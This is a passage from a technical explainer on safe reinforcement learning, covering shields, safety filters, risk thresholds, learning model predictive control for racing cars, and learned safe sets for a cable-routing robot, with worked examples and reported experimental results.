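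The size of this probability makes no difference to a worst-case shield. Both actions at 4 can lead to 5, so the second pass deletes 4. The third pass keeps 3, because the robot can go back to 2 from there. The certified set has shrunk to $\{1,2,3\}$, so the shield now forbids going forward from 3, and a robot that starts at 4 has no guarantee.

A *probabilistic shield*, an approach that Jansen and colleagues developed, compares the risk of each action with a threshold $\varepsilon$ that the designer chooses. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action $u$ over the next $h$ steps as

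$$\text{risk}_h(x,u) = \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,u)\; r_{h-1}(x'),$$

where $r_{h-1}(x')$ is the chance of failing within the remaining steps if the system acts as safely as possible from $x'$ onwards. The robot can avoid the stairwell for ever from 3 and cannot avoid it from 5, so going back from 4 has a risk of $0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.01$. Going forward has a risk of 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the shield allows the robot to be at 4 and to go back from there. The calculation has to look at least two steps ahead, since the robot cannot fall from 4 in a single step and a shorter horizon would give both actions a risk of zero.

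With $\varepsilon = 0.005$, both actions at 4 exceed the threshold. Rieder and colleagues call such a state *dangerous*, and their shield allows only the least risky action, which is again to go back. At 3, however, the stricter threshold means the shield no longer lets the robot go forward.

The threshold applies to one decision at a time, but the risks accumulate. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the robot may step from 3 to 4 and back any number of times, because each trip carries a risk of only 1%. After 100 trips, the probability that it has fallen is about 63%. For this reason, the guarantee in Goodall and Belardinelli's *RECREG* limits the sum of the thresholds.

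### A shield for a learning agent

In 2015, Bloem and colleagues proposed attaching a shield to a finished system to enforce safety rules at runtime. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to an agent that is still learning. The paper treats safety as a game in which the environment chooses what happens and the agent chooses an action. The agent loses if the game ever reaches a failure. The states from which the agent can always avoid losing are called the *winning region*, which is the set of states that remain after the deletion algorithm has run.

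Alshiekh and colleagues write the safety rules in *temporal logic*, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". A computer translates the rules into a small machine whose state records the relevant parts of the past. Each state of the game combines a state of this machine with a state of a simplified model of the environment.

The running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and must learn to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. Each second, between zero and one litre flows out, and between one and two litres flow in if the valve is open. The shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because six litres could flow in before the valve may close. It also prevents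 the agent from closing the valve below 4 litres, because three litres could drain before it may reopen. The game has 602 states. The model leaves out the heater's energy consumption, which the agent has to learn.

The shield can act before or after the agent's choice. A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. A post-posed shield also works for a policy that has finished learning and has no information about the shield. The agent has more influence over the replacement if it submits a ranked list of actions, because the shield then carries out the first safe one.

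When the shield replaces an action, the designer can penalize the agent's original action or credit it with the reward that the replacement earned. Neither option guarantees that the agent will stop proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

Alshiekh and colleagues also show that a shield does not stop a learning algorithm from converging. The environment and the shield together behave like another standard environment, so an algorithm that converges in every standard environment converges in this one. This argument requires the agent to observe the shield's memory as well as the environment. If the shield picks a replacement action at random, the probabilities must not change over time.

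They tested shields on four problems:

- **Two grid worlds.** A robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting a wall. In one world it also must not stay on a bomb for more than two steps, and in the other it had to avoid a moving opponent. The computer built the shields in 2 and 0.6 seconds. Only the unshielded robots ever received negative rewards.
- **A simulated car.** It learned to drive clockwise around a block. With a shield it never crashed and learned faster. Without one it was still crashing at the end of training.
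- **The Atari game *Seaquest*.** The submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and must not surface without divers while it had enough oxygen. The shield prevented all violations and left the score unchanged.
- **The water tank.** Shielded and unshielded agents both found the best policy, and the shielded ones found it much sooner.

Part of the speed-up in the grid worlds came from the ranked lists. When the shield rejected three actions and carried out a fourth, the agent learned about four actions in one step. In the world with the opponent, only the agent that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalties found the shortest route.

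The shields had very good information in these tests. The models of the grid worlds were exact, and in *Seaquest* the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator, while the agent saw only the screen. The construction also stops restricting actions when the system does something its model rules out. If the tank gains five litres in a second, for example, the game counts as won and the shield allows every action from then on. In contrast, the check on Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor switched to the safe policy when measurements contradicted the model.

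### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski and colleagues sort 47 papers on provably safe reinforcement learning by how the method changes the agent's action. *Masking* lets the agent choose only among safe actions, as a preemptive shield does. *Replacement* exchanges an unsafe action for a safe one, which can be chosen at random or come from a backup policy, as in the F-16 and in recovery-based shielding. *Projection* picks the safe action closest to the agent's proposal, as the barrier-function filter did for the braking vehicle.

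The choice affects what the agent tries during training. Suppose it would choose three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is unsafe. Masking rescales the other two to 0.6 and 0.4, which preserves the agent's relative preference between them. Random replacement divides the 0.5 equally between them, giving 0.55 and 0.45. This encourages exploration but makes less use of what the agent has already learned. When actions are continuous, such as motor torques, projection moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe range. The agent then tries actions at the edge far more often than those inside the range, and actions at the edge often leave it with fewer safe choices at the next step.

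Masking is simple for a short list of actions but difficult for a continuous range. Krasowski and colleagues propose a version that scales the full range down to the safe one. If torques run from −1 to 1 and only those from −0.2 to 0.2 are safe, a proposal of 1 becomes 0.2. The safe range has to be a box with the same centre as the full range, so the method discards safe actions outside that box.

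Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods, using the same certified set for each, on two simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They trained five versions of common learning algorithms, ten times each. All the protected agents stayed safe throughout, while the unprotected ones violated the constraints even after training had converged.

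On the quadrotor task, random replacement earned more reward on average than masking or projection and intervened less. Small numerical errors also left projection's optimisation problem without a solution, so the method needed a fallback. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the designer already has a suitable barrier function or predictive filter.

Penalising each intervention gave the best results with both replacement and projection, and the penalised agents earned a higher average reward than the unprotected ones. In Alshiekh and colleagues' grid world with the opponent, however, the penalised agents settled for a longer route. Krasowski and colleagues warn that a penalty may need careful tuning in other tasks, or may fail altogether. Two stabilisation tasks are also a narrow basis for ranking the methods, because in both the agent only has to stay near a resting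 point and can do this well without passing close to failure.

### Whether a shield limits what an agent can learn

Many researchers expect a shield to make an agent worse at its task. The agent gets no experience of unsafe actions, and if it does not know about the shield, it may keep proposing actions that the shield overrides, making the machine jerk back and forth. Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor learned slowly, and some of Goodall and Belardinelli's shielded agents earned low rewards. These results seem to support this view.

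Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that the loss is not inherent in the method. They consider a *perfect* filter $\phi$, which turns every unsafe action into a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. An action counts as safe if it is certain to keep the system in the largest controlled invariant set. If an agent trained behind this filter comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return there, then the agent and filter together come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy that never fails. (Here $\varepsilon$ is a shortfall in reward and has nothing to do with the risk threshold.)

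The core of the proof is short. Let $Q(x,u)$ be the long-run reward from carrying out action $u$ in state $x$ and then behaving as well as possible. Behind the filter, an agent that proposes $u$ receives $Q(x,\phi(x,u))$. Whatever it proposes, the result is a safe action, and it can obtain any safe action by proposing it. Therefore

$$\sup_{u} Q(x,\phi(x,u)) = \sup_{u \text{ safe}} Q(x,u).$$

In every state, the agent's best choice with the filter has the same value as the best safe choice without it, so the two problems have the same optimal value.

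The theorem assumes that every training episode starts inside the largest safe set and that the rewards are bounded. The environment, the rewards and the filter must not change, which excludes shields that grow during learning. The learning algorithm must also converge in the filtered environment, which usually means that it must keep exploring enough. Finally, the same filter must remain in place after training. At position 4 of the dry corridor, the robot goes back whether it proposes "back" or "forward", so it has no reason to prefer either, and without the filter it may well walk into the stairwell.

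The theorem compares the agent only with policies that never fail, so it does not reduce the reward lost by requiring safety. Suppose the robot in the wet corridor earns a point for every visit to 4. A perfect filter never lets it go there, so the best safe policy earns nothing, and the robot learns that policy without any loss. A robot that ignored the danger would collect 100 points on average before it fell.

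The theorem also does not rule out losses from a filter that is stricter than necessary. If a cautious engineer left 4 off the list when the floor was dry, the robot would lose points that it could have earned safely. Goodall and Belardinelli's one-legged robot, which never learned to hop, had this problem. The slow learning of Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor is also consistent with the theorem, which concerns the end of training, not how long it takes.

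Oh and colleagues tested the approach in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In one task, a small two-wheeled car had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or a surrounding wall. In a second, it had to drive as fast as possible along a circle inside a wall. The car's sensors supply 72 numbers in the first task and 40 in the second, far too many to calculate the largest safe set exactly, so the researchers trained a backup policy and a neural network that estimates which states are safe.

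One filter relied on the network's estimate. The other simulated the backup policy for up to 100 steps and allowed an action only if the car could come to rest without touching anything. With the simulating filter, the car committed no violations in any of the five training runs for each task. With the filter that used the network's estimate, it committed some, but fewer than with either of two methods that used no filter. One of these methods ended the episode after a violation, and the other, CPO, limited the expected number of violations.

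Both filtered agents ended with at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. On the circle task, the agent with the simulating filter learned faster and finished with the highest reward. Oh and colleagues suggest that an unfiltered car often hits the wall when driving fast near the circle, so the filter spares the agent many useless attempts. On the goal task, where the direct route is often clear, the filter made little difference to the reward.

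The experiments agree with the theorem but do not test it directly, because neither filter was perfect. The violation counts also cover only the training of the main policy, which took 100,000 steps on one task and 150,000 on the other. The safety policy had already trained for two million steps in the simulator, where crashing does no damage. On a real robot, most of the danger would come from that earlier training.

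### Making a shield readable

A shield is usually a large table of the actions allowed in each state. The table doesn't include the reasons for its rules, so an engineer reading it will struggle to notice that a rule or a part of the model is wrong. Rieder and colleagues convert the table into *decision trees*, which are sequences of simple questions such as "is the car ahead less than 10 metres away?"

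The first tree sorts states into four groups. The shield allows every action in *safe* states and only some in *critical* states. In *dangerous* states every action exceeds the risk threshold, and in *unsafe* states the failure has already happened. With a threshold of 5%, positions 1 to 3 of the wet corridor are safe, 4 is critical, 5 is dangerous and 6 is unsafe. A second tree shows which actions the shield allows in states like the current one. If the user asks why an action is forbidden, a third tree shows the most likely ways it would end in failure. In one slippery grid world with a threshold of 7.5%, this tree explained why moving north was forbidden by listing paths into a hole with a combined probability of 8%.

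Storing a shield as decision trees instead of a table can make it much smaller. For a simulated three-lane motorway where the car can change speed, the shield's table has 232,216 entries, while a single decision tree for the same shield has 555 nodes. In the hierarchy, the first tree has 57 nodes and the second-level trees average about 45. For the same road at a fixed speed, a single tree has only 18 nodes, and the hierarchy hardly reduces the size.

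The trees reproduce the shield's decisions exactly, so no accuracy is lost in making them clear. But they are based on the model, so they leave out any hazard the model omits. Users can help the program by supplying useful quantities, such as the distance to the nearest hole. Rieder and colleagues measured only the size of the trees and left the question of whether people understand them to a future study.

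### Learning about danger without a model

Every shield needs a model that shows where each action might lead. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) avoids this requirement with *risk-sensitive* learning, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes instead of averaging them with good ones. The designer still specifies which states are failures, but the agent learns the effects of its actions from experience.

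The method divides control between an emergency controller, which tries to keep the system from failing for as long as possible, and a regular one. Under a fixed policy, the probability of avoiding failure for $n$ steps shrinks roughly like $\Lambda^n$ for large $n$. With $\Lambda = 0.99$, this probability falls by about 1% per step, and with $\Lambda = 1$ it stops falling. The emergency controller learns to maximise $\Lambda$ even if the regular controller chooses the worst action for safety. The regular controller learns more slowly and minimises the average running cost, assuming that the system will survive.

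Lin and colleagues prove that the emergency policy eventually prevents all failures if some emergency policy can prevent failure from every permitted state. This condition is strong because it means that the permitted states already form a controlled invariant set, and the agent only has to find the actions that keep it in that set. In the corridor, positions 1 to 5 do not meet the condition, because no policy can prevent failure from position 5. The deletion algorithm could first remove 5 from the permitted states, but it needs a model.

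The guarantee also applies only to the policy reached after unlimited learning, so it does not cover exploration or the policy after any finite number of steps. An agent without a model learns that stairs are dangerous by falling down them, whereas a worst-case shield with a correct model prevents the first fall. Risk-sensitive learning therefore suits simulators and cheap machines, where failures during training do not matter much.

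### The cost of the model and the number of states

Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main drawback of shielding and consider it unavoidable, since nobody can tell which actions are safe in a state without knowing roughly what they do. The model can be crude as long as it is conservative. For the water tank, it needs to include only the limits of the flows. For the wet corridor, a worst-case shield needs a model in which the robot can slip, but the model doesn't have to include how often. A probabilistic shield also needs the probability. If the true chance of slipping is 10% and the model has 1%, a shield with a threshold of 5% allows an action that it should forbid.

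The shield also needs the correct current state of the system. Krasowski and colleagues point out that the component that interprets sensor data needs its own verification, because even a correct table can allow an unsafe action if that component misidentifies the state.

The deletion algorithm is fast for a moderate number of states. Rieder and colleagues computed shields for grids of 50 by 50 squares in about 15 seconds on a laptop, and the largest motorway shield took 50 seconds. But each new variable multiplies the number of states, as it does in a Hamilton–Jacobi grid, so designers leave out variables that do not affect safety. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield for a car tracked only which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall.

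For a continuous system, engineers can divide the state space into finitely many cells and treat each cell as one state. An action may take the system to different cells depending on where in the current cell it starts, so the model has to include every cell the system could reach. Large cells make these possible outcomes more numerous, and the algorithm then deletes many safe states. Small cells avoid this but increase the number of states.

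A model of this kind has to assume some limit on the disturbance. In *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers*, Ait Si, Girard and Saoud (2026) instead compute how much extra disturbance a finished controller can tolerate. They measure how far inside the required set of cells the system lands after each action. If every possible landing point is more than 20 cm from the edge, an unexpected push of 20 cm cannot move the system out of the set. The margin can differ between cells and between actions. Ait Si and colleagues prove that their margins are larger than those from an earlier, more general method. The engineer still has to measure whether the real pushes stay below the margin.

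## Racing cars and cable-routing robots that return to past successes

To build a shield for a finite world, a computer works out the safe states from a model. When a machine repeats a task, such as driving laps of a race track, its past runs give more direct evidence of which states are safe. Once a car has completed a lap without leaving the track, we know it can finish the lap from every state it passed through.

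Rosolia and Borrelli (2016) based a controller on this evidence in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks. A Data-Driven Control Framework*. *Model predictive control* means making a new short plan at every step, as a predictive safety filter does. In the learning version, every plan must end in a state reached in a past successful run.

The deployment objective is to complete the task, so this certified set depends more on the task than any of the earlier ones. A car parked unharmed beside the track is outside the set unless a successful lap passed through that spot. Reversing the direction of the race invalidates all the certificates, even though the car and the track stay the same.

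### Recorded runs as certificates

Let $x_t^i$ be the state at step $t$ of run $i$, and let $M^j$ contain those of the runs 0 to $j$ that reached the target without breaking a constraint. The *sampled safe set* after run $j$ is

$$SS^j = \bigcup_{i \in M^j} \{x_0^i, x_1^i, x_2^i, \ldots\},$$

which is the collection of all states that the system visited on successful runs. The certificate for each state is the rest of the recording. Without disturbances, repeating the recorded actions from the same state produces the same path to the target. The set also avoids the problem of the drone whose whitelist lacked point B, because it contains every state along each route.

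Adding a state to this set doesn't require a model, so an engineer who cannot write down the equations for a sliding tyre can still add states by recording a lap. But a few laps cover almost none of the states a car could be in, and the method needs at least one success to start from. Rosolia and Borrelli suggest driving the first lap very slowly with a simple controller. *Learning Model Predictive Control with Error Dynamics Regression for Autonomous Racing* (2023) also allows laps by a human driver.

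The controller stores a number $Q(x)$ with each recorded state, which is the cost of completing the task from there. In a race this is the number of time steps the car still needed. If several runs passed through the same state, $Q$ takes the lowest of their costs. At each step of run $j$, the controller solves

$$\min_{u_0,\ldots,u_{N-1}} \; \big[\, h(x_0,u_0) + h(x_1,u_1) + \cdots + h(x_{N-1},u_{N-1}) + Q(x_N) \,\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_N \in SS^{j-1},$$

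where the planned states follow the model and satisfy the constraints. The cost $h$ of each step is 1 until the car reaches the finish, so the whole expression is the predicted time to the finish.

Only the last planned state has to be in the set. The states before it can be new as long as they break no constraint, which lets the controller improve. The car can take a bend more tightly than before if it can rejoin an old lap within $N$ steps. If the run succeeds, its new states are added to the set, and the next run can start its shortcuts from them.

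### Why the controller always has a plan

Rosolia and Borrelli prove that this kind of controller cannot drive the car into a state from which no plan satisfies the constraints, a property called *recursive feasibility*. The proof is by induction and assumes an exact model, no disturbances, and the same starting state and constraints for every run.

At the start of a run, the first $N$ actions of any earlier successful run form a valid plan because they break no constraint and end in a state in the set.

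Now suppose that the controller has a valid plan at some later step:

$$u_0,\; u_1,\; \ldots,\; u_{N-1}, \quad\text{ending in } z \in SS^{j-1}.$$

Since $z$ is in the set, an earlier run visited it. The recording contains the action $u^\star$ that the controller took there and the state $z'$ that followed, which is also in the set. The car carries out $u_0$ and arrives exactly where the model predicted. The controller can then drop $u_0$ from the front of the plan and append $u^\star$:

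$$u_1,\; \ldots,\; u_{N-1},\; u^\star, \quad\text{ending in } z' \in SS^{j-1}.$$

This is a valid plan with the same number of actions, so the controller always has a plan to use, even if it doesn't find a better one. Here the planner extends the old plan with the action that worked last time, whereas for the braking vehicle it could append "stay stopped".

The same argument shows that the car reaches its target. The shifted plan's cost equals the old plan's cost minus the cost of the step the car has just taken, and the controller picks a plan whose cost is no higher. The predicted remaining cost therefore falls at every step. An invariant set needs such a falling quantity when the objective is to reach a target and not just to stay safe.

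The cost also never increases from one run to the next. At the start of a run, the controller can copy the previous run, so the cost of its first plan is no higher than that run's cost, and the actual cost never exceeds that of the first plan.

Rosolia and Borrelli tested the method on a simulated car that starts at rest and must stop at a point 54 units away, with an elliptical obstacle in between. The car can choose any heading at each step and change its speed by at most one unit. A simple search found the first route.

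| Run | Steps to reach the target |
|---|---|
| 0 (first route) | 39 |
| 1 | 21 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 17 |
| 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 16 |

Even without the obstacle, a car with this acceleration limit would need 15 steps, so the final route can hardly be improved. In a second version, the controller was not given the limit and started with an estimate that was a quarter of the true value. It treated the estimate and its error as part of the state. After seven runs, it had identified the limit and again needed 16 steps.

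In general, the method only finds a local optimum, because every plan has to end on a recorded route. If the first route passes an obstacle on the left, later routes must do the same, even if the right is faster, unless $N$ steps are enough to pass on the right and rejoin a recorded route.

### Filling the gaps between recorded states

If a plan must end at one of many recorded states, the computer has to compare those states one by one, which is slow. It also has to reject any plan that ends a centimetre away from a recorded state. In *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks*, Rosolia and Borrelli (2017) remove both problems for linear systems by letting the plan end anywhere in the *convex hull* of the recorded states, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

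Every such average is also certified if the system is linear and the constraints on states and actions are convex. Let $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k$, and let $x = \sum_i \lambda_i z_i$ be an average of recorded states $z_i$, with weights $\lambda_i \ge 0$ that add up to 1. Let $u_i$ be the action the controller took at $z_i$, and $z_i^+$ the state that followed. Averaging the recorded actions with the same weights gives

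$$Ax + B\sum_i \lambda_i u_i = \sum_i \lambda_i (Az_i + Bu_i) = \sum_i \lambda_i z_i^+.$$

The next state is an average of recorded states, so it is also in the hull. The action limits and state constraints are convex, so the averaged action and state satisfy them. The hull is therefore a controlled invariant set, and the proof of recursive feasibility works as before with the averaged action at the end of the plan.

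For example, suppose a vehicle is approaching a wall. Its controller updates once a second, and its model subtracts the current speed from the distance at each update. On one successful run, the vehicle was 10 m from the wall at 4 m/s and slowed by 2 m/s, reaching 6 m at 2 m/s. On another, it was at 4 m and 2 m/s and slowed by 1 m/s, reaching 2 m at 1 m/s. If the vehicle is now at 7 m and 3 m/s, where it has never been before, it can slow by 1.5 m/s and reach 4 m at 1.5 m/s, halfway between the two recorded results.

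The hull turns the search into a convex optimisation problem, which according to Rosolia and Borrelli reduces computation by several orders of magnitude.

Averaging the positions from successful laps can be unsafe for a car. Suppose one lap passes 2 m to the left of a stack of tyres and another passes 2 m to the right. The average of the two positions is in the middle of the stack, so certifying every state in the convex hull would count a crash as safe. The constraint set is not convex, because it has a hole where the tyres are.

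Averaging can also fail on an empty track. In the model with the obstacle, suppose two cars travel at 2 m/s, one heading 60° to the left of the road's direction and the other 60° to the right. After a second, each is 1 m further along the road, and so is the average of their positions. A car that starts halfway between them at 2 m/s can't reach that average, because it travels 2 m whatever its heading. It may still have a safe way to continue, but the proof no longer guarantees one. Rosolia and Borrelli warn in their 2016 paper that the hull generally loses its guarantees for nonlinear systems.

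### Learning to race

Racing controllers use the hull anyway, because searching separate points takes too long at speed. They also have to learn the car's dynamics, since nobody has an exact model of tyres near the limit of their grip. The racing experiments therefore test whether the idea works in practice when the proof doesn't apply.

In *Autonomous Racing using Learning Model Predictive Control*, Rosolia, Carvalho and Borrelli (2016) first tested their controller on one corner in CarSim, a detailed vehicle simulator. The controller planned one second ahead and estimated the car's dynamics from earlier runs. The car first drove slowly along the road, and its travel time then fell with each run until it settled. By then, the car slowed before the corner, cut across it right up to the permitted edge and accelerated after the midpoint, as racing drivers do. On the 45th run, the controller's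 one-step predictions of forward speed were off by at most 0.06 m/s.

The method's definition of success must also cover what happens after the finish line, because a car can complete a lap but be going too fast to make the next bend. The simulation study assumes that some controller can keep the car on the road from any state beyond the line. On a circuit, each lap begins in the state where the last one ended. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Competitive Autonomous Racing* (2020) describes how to join the laps by subtracting the length of the track from the car's position as it crosses the line.

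Rosolia and Borrelli (2019), in *Learning How to Autonomously Race a Car*, moved to a one-tenth-scale physical car on oval and L-shaped tracks. They store two consecutive laps as one recording, so the set continues past the finish line. The car's state has six variables, including its distance along the track and from the centreline. In these coordinates, the track's edges are simple limits even in a bend, which keeps the constraint set convex as long as the track is clear.

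The controller also reduces the error from averaging by using only nearby states. At each step, it selects 20 recorded states from each of the last two laps, choosing those closest to where its plan should end, and forms the convex hull of those 40 points. If the car behaves almost linearly across this small region, the averaging argument nearly holds. Planning 1.2 seconds ahead took less than 10 milliseconds on average, compared with 90 milliseconds for an earlier version that described the safe set with polynomials.

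The car began with two laps at a constant 1.2 m/s. Its lap times then fell until they levelled off after 29 laps. It learned to brake just before the bends and accelerate out of them. Its sideways acceleration came close to 1 g, which Rosolia and Borrelli calculate is the most its tyres could provide.

These results show that past successes are a very good guide for improving a lap but weaker evidence of safety. A state from a lap at 1 g is certified only for a track with the same grip. On a dusty bend, the car would slide wide and have no spare grip to correct the slide. Using only the last two laps makes this worse, because the controller discards the slow early laps, which had the largest margins. A cautious design could keep those laps as a fallback.

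### When repeating an action gives a different result

A past success is a much weaker certificate if disturbances can affect the system. Suppose a vehicle 10.5 m from a wall at 10 m/s brakes at 5 m/s² in still air. It stops with half a metre to spare, so its starting state is added to the certified set. The next day, the vehicle brakes from the same state, but a tailwind accelerates it towards the wall at 1 m/s². It now needs 12.5 m to stop, so it hits the wall despite starting from a certified state.

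Rosolia, Zhang and Borrelli (2019), in *Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative Tasks*, explain that a recorded run reflects only one sequence of disturbances. Under a different sequence, the same policy can take the system from a recorded state to an unrecorded one that may not be safe. The proof also fails because, after the first action, the system is no longer exactly at the predicted state, so the remaining planned actions may not lead to the set.

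The remedy is to certify every state that the system could have visited, as well as those it did visit. Rosolia and Borrelli (2019), in *Sample-Based Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems*, define $\mathcal{R}_k$ as the set of all states the system could be in after $k$ steps under the policy of that run, for any disturbances within a known bound. The safe set is then

$$SS = \mathcal{R}_0 \cup \mathcal{R}_1 \cup \mathcal{R}_2 \cup \cdots \cup O,$$

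where $O$ is a small region around the target in which a simple linear controller can hold the system despite the disturbances. Whatever happens in $\mathcal{R}_k$, the next state is in $\mathcal{R}_{k+1}$, so the union is invariant again. For linear systems, so is its convex hull. The plan must also consist of policies that react to the measured state, because a fixed list of actions cannot correct for a gust.

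This version needs no demonstration. It begins with only $O$ and starts each new run from the furthest state, in a direction the designer chooses, from which it can still guarantee a return to the current certified set. The certified set therefore grows outwards from the target, and the worst-case cost from a given starting state never rises from one run to the next.

The controller needs a lot of computation because it has to consider every combination of extreme disturbances over the length of the plan. If the disturbance has four extreme values, a plan of five steps has 1,024 combinations and a plan of ten has more than a million. Rosolia and Borrelli's practical algorithm approximates the set from simulated runs with random disturbances. These runs can miss the rare sequences of disturbances that lead furthest from the target, so the approximate set does not have the full guarantee.

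An inexact model causes similar problems. *Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems* (2025) shows how to learn a set from past runs and proves that the set is invariant for a range of possible model parameters, again for linear systems with bounded disturbances.

*SIT-LMPC* (Zang, Amine and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to nonlinear systems with random disturbances. Its controller simulates many random action sequences in parallel on a graphics processor and penalizes plans that leave the constraint set or end outside the hull of past successes. A fixed large penalty would make the controller too conservative, so it tries many penalty weights at once and uses the best-performing plan that meets all the requirements. If no plan does, it uses the one that violates them least. The controller runs more than 100 times a second on a small off-road vehicle, and its performance improved from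 run to run in simulations and on hardware.

The safety argument for this vehicle is weaker than the one for linear systems. Each recorded run covers only one sequence of disturbances, the hull can contain unsafe states, and a penalty discourages violations but does not rule them out. Like the race car's lap times, the results are evidence that returning to past successes works well, but they do not prove that it always will.

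### Learning the set from images

All of these controllers describe a state with a handful of variables. A robot that moves a cable can't do this, because the cable can bend into countless shapes and the robot sees only camera images. Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) adapted the method to this case in *LS3* and called it *Latent Space Safe Sets*.

A neural network called an *encoder* compresses each 64-by-64-pixel image into 32 numbers. These numbers form the *latent* state, in which the robot does all its planning. Other networks predict how the latent state will change after an action, whether the state shows a completed task or a violation, and how much longer the task will take.

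Another network, $f$, represents the safe set by estimating the probability that a state belongs to a successful run. Wilcox and colleagues chose a classifier because checking an image against every stored success takes longer as the collection grows, and because a convex hull describes sets of images poorly. They train it with states from successful runs as positive examples and all other recorded states as negative examples.

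These labels are too harsh on some states. A robot may start in a perfectly good position and then fail because it tries something new, and every state on that run would count as a negative example. Wilcox and colleagues therefore train the classifier towards the target

$$y_t = \max\{\mathbf{1}[s_t \text{ is on a successful run}],\; \gamma f(s_{t+1})\},$$

where the first term is 1 for a state on a successful run and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1. If a failed run passes through a state that the classifier rates at 1, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ the state one step earlier gets a target of 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and the next 0.73. The reasoning is sound in a world without chance, because the recording contains an action that leads from the earlier state to the safe one. But the classifier supplies its own training targets in this way, so an overrated state also raises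 the ratings of the states before it.

The robot plans three to five steps ahead by sampling 1,000 or 2,000 action sequences, simulating each of them 20 times with the learned model and refining the best. An acceptable plan must satisfy two conditions:

- Its last state must be in the learned safe set, which contains the states that $f$ rates above a threshold.
- At each step, the estimated probability of a violation must be at most 20%.

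The threshold for the safe set usually starts at 0.8. If no plan satisfies the condition, the program multiplies the threshold by 0.8 and searches again, lowering it to 0.64, then 0.51, until it finds a plan that does. Auto GCAS takes over when the F-16's margin runs out, but this robot has no trusted backup policy, so the program has to accept one of the planner's options. A state can therefore enter the safe set just because the planner found nothing better.

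Rosolia and Borrelli's set contains only states the system has visited, whereas the classifier also labels unseen states, which a learned model predicts and a learned encoder describes. The certificate is therefore now a prediction rather than a fact about a past run, with no bound on how often it is wrong. Wilcox and colleagues acknowledge that practical approximations of this kind give up the theoretical guarantees.

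Besides the safe set, which acts as a whitelist, Wilcox and colleagues use a blacklist in the form of a network trained to recognise constraint violations. Rosolia and Borrelli could write their constraints as formulas, but a robot that sees only images has to learn what a violation looks like. The network learns from examples, which someone has to produce by letting a robot fail or by steering it into an obstacle. The safe set restricts only the last state of a plan, so on the way there the robot may pass through any state that the network does not recognise as a violation. In one simulated task, the robot committed more violations when the researchers removed the network.

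### Four tasks for the learned safe set

Wilcox and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks and one physical one:

- **Navigation.** A point has to move around a large obstacle to a goal. The robot began with 50 successful demonstrations and 50 runs with violations.
- **Reaching.** An arm with two joints has to reach a target without its tip entering a forbidden zone. It began with 50 demonstrations, 50 runs with violations and 100 short random runs.
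- **Pushing.** A robot has to push three blocks forward, one after another, without pushing any of them off the table. It began with 500 demonstrations and 300 runs with random movements, violations or both.
- **Cable routing.** A da Vinci surgical robot has to guide the end of a red cable to a target while keeping the cable and its own arm away from an obstacle. It began with 420 demonstrations and 150 random runs.

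The simulated results cover all the attempts during training, averaged over ten repetitions. Recovery RL, which uses a separate learned policy to steer away from violations, serves as a comparison:

| Task | Safe set: success | Safe set: violations | No safe set: success | No safe set: violations | Recovery RL: success | Recovery RL: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 98.8% | 0.5% | 81.8% | 1.9% | 0% | 0.1% |
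| Reaching | 87.0% | 10.2% | 73.6% | 24.7% | 47.3% | 14.2% |
| Pushing | 64.8% | 10.7% | 36.6% | 12.2% | 46.6% | 5.4% |

Requiring plans to end in the safe set increased success on every task. It also cut violations by more than half in navigation and reaching, but only slightly in pushing. Without the recursive training target, the robot learned reaching more slowly and did much worse at pushing.

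Recovery RL committed fewer violations in two of the tasks. Wilcox and colleagues attribute this to its low success rate, since a robot that makes no progress spends little time near the obstacle. This explanation is convincing for navigation, where Recovery RL never reached the goal. It is less so for pushing, where Recovery RL succeeded in almost half of its attempts and had about 12 violations per 100 successes, compared with about 17 for the safe set. A violation rate above 10% would in any case be unacceptable for most physical machines.

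The length of the plan also mattered in pushing, and three steps worked best. With long plans, errors in the learned model built up and the robot strayed too far from its past successes. With single-step plans, it stayed so close to them that it could hardly improve. Rosolia and Borrelli's model was exact, so it had no errors to build up, and their theorem holds for plans of any length.

Wilcox and colleagues trained the surgical robot three times, allowing at most 50 steps per attempt. The demonstrations took the cable high over the obstacle, which was safe but slow. The robot soon found a faster route and completed the task consistently. Recovery RL and another method that began from the same demonstrations failed to learn the task and committed more violations. Three training runs on one task with a fixed start and goal give little evidence of how the robot would cope with a different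 cable or a new obstacle.

### Later methods

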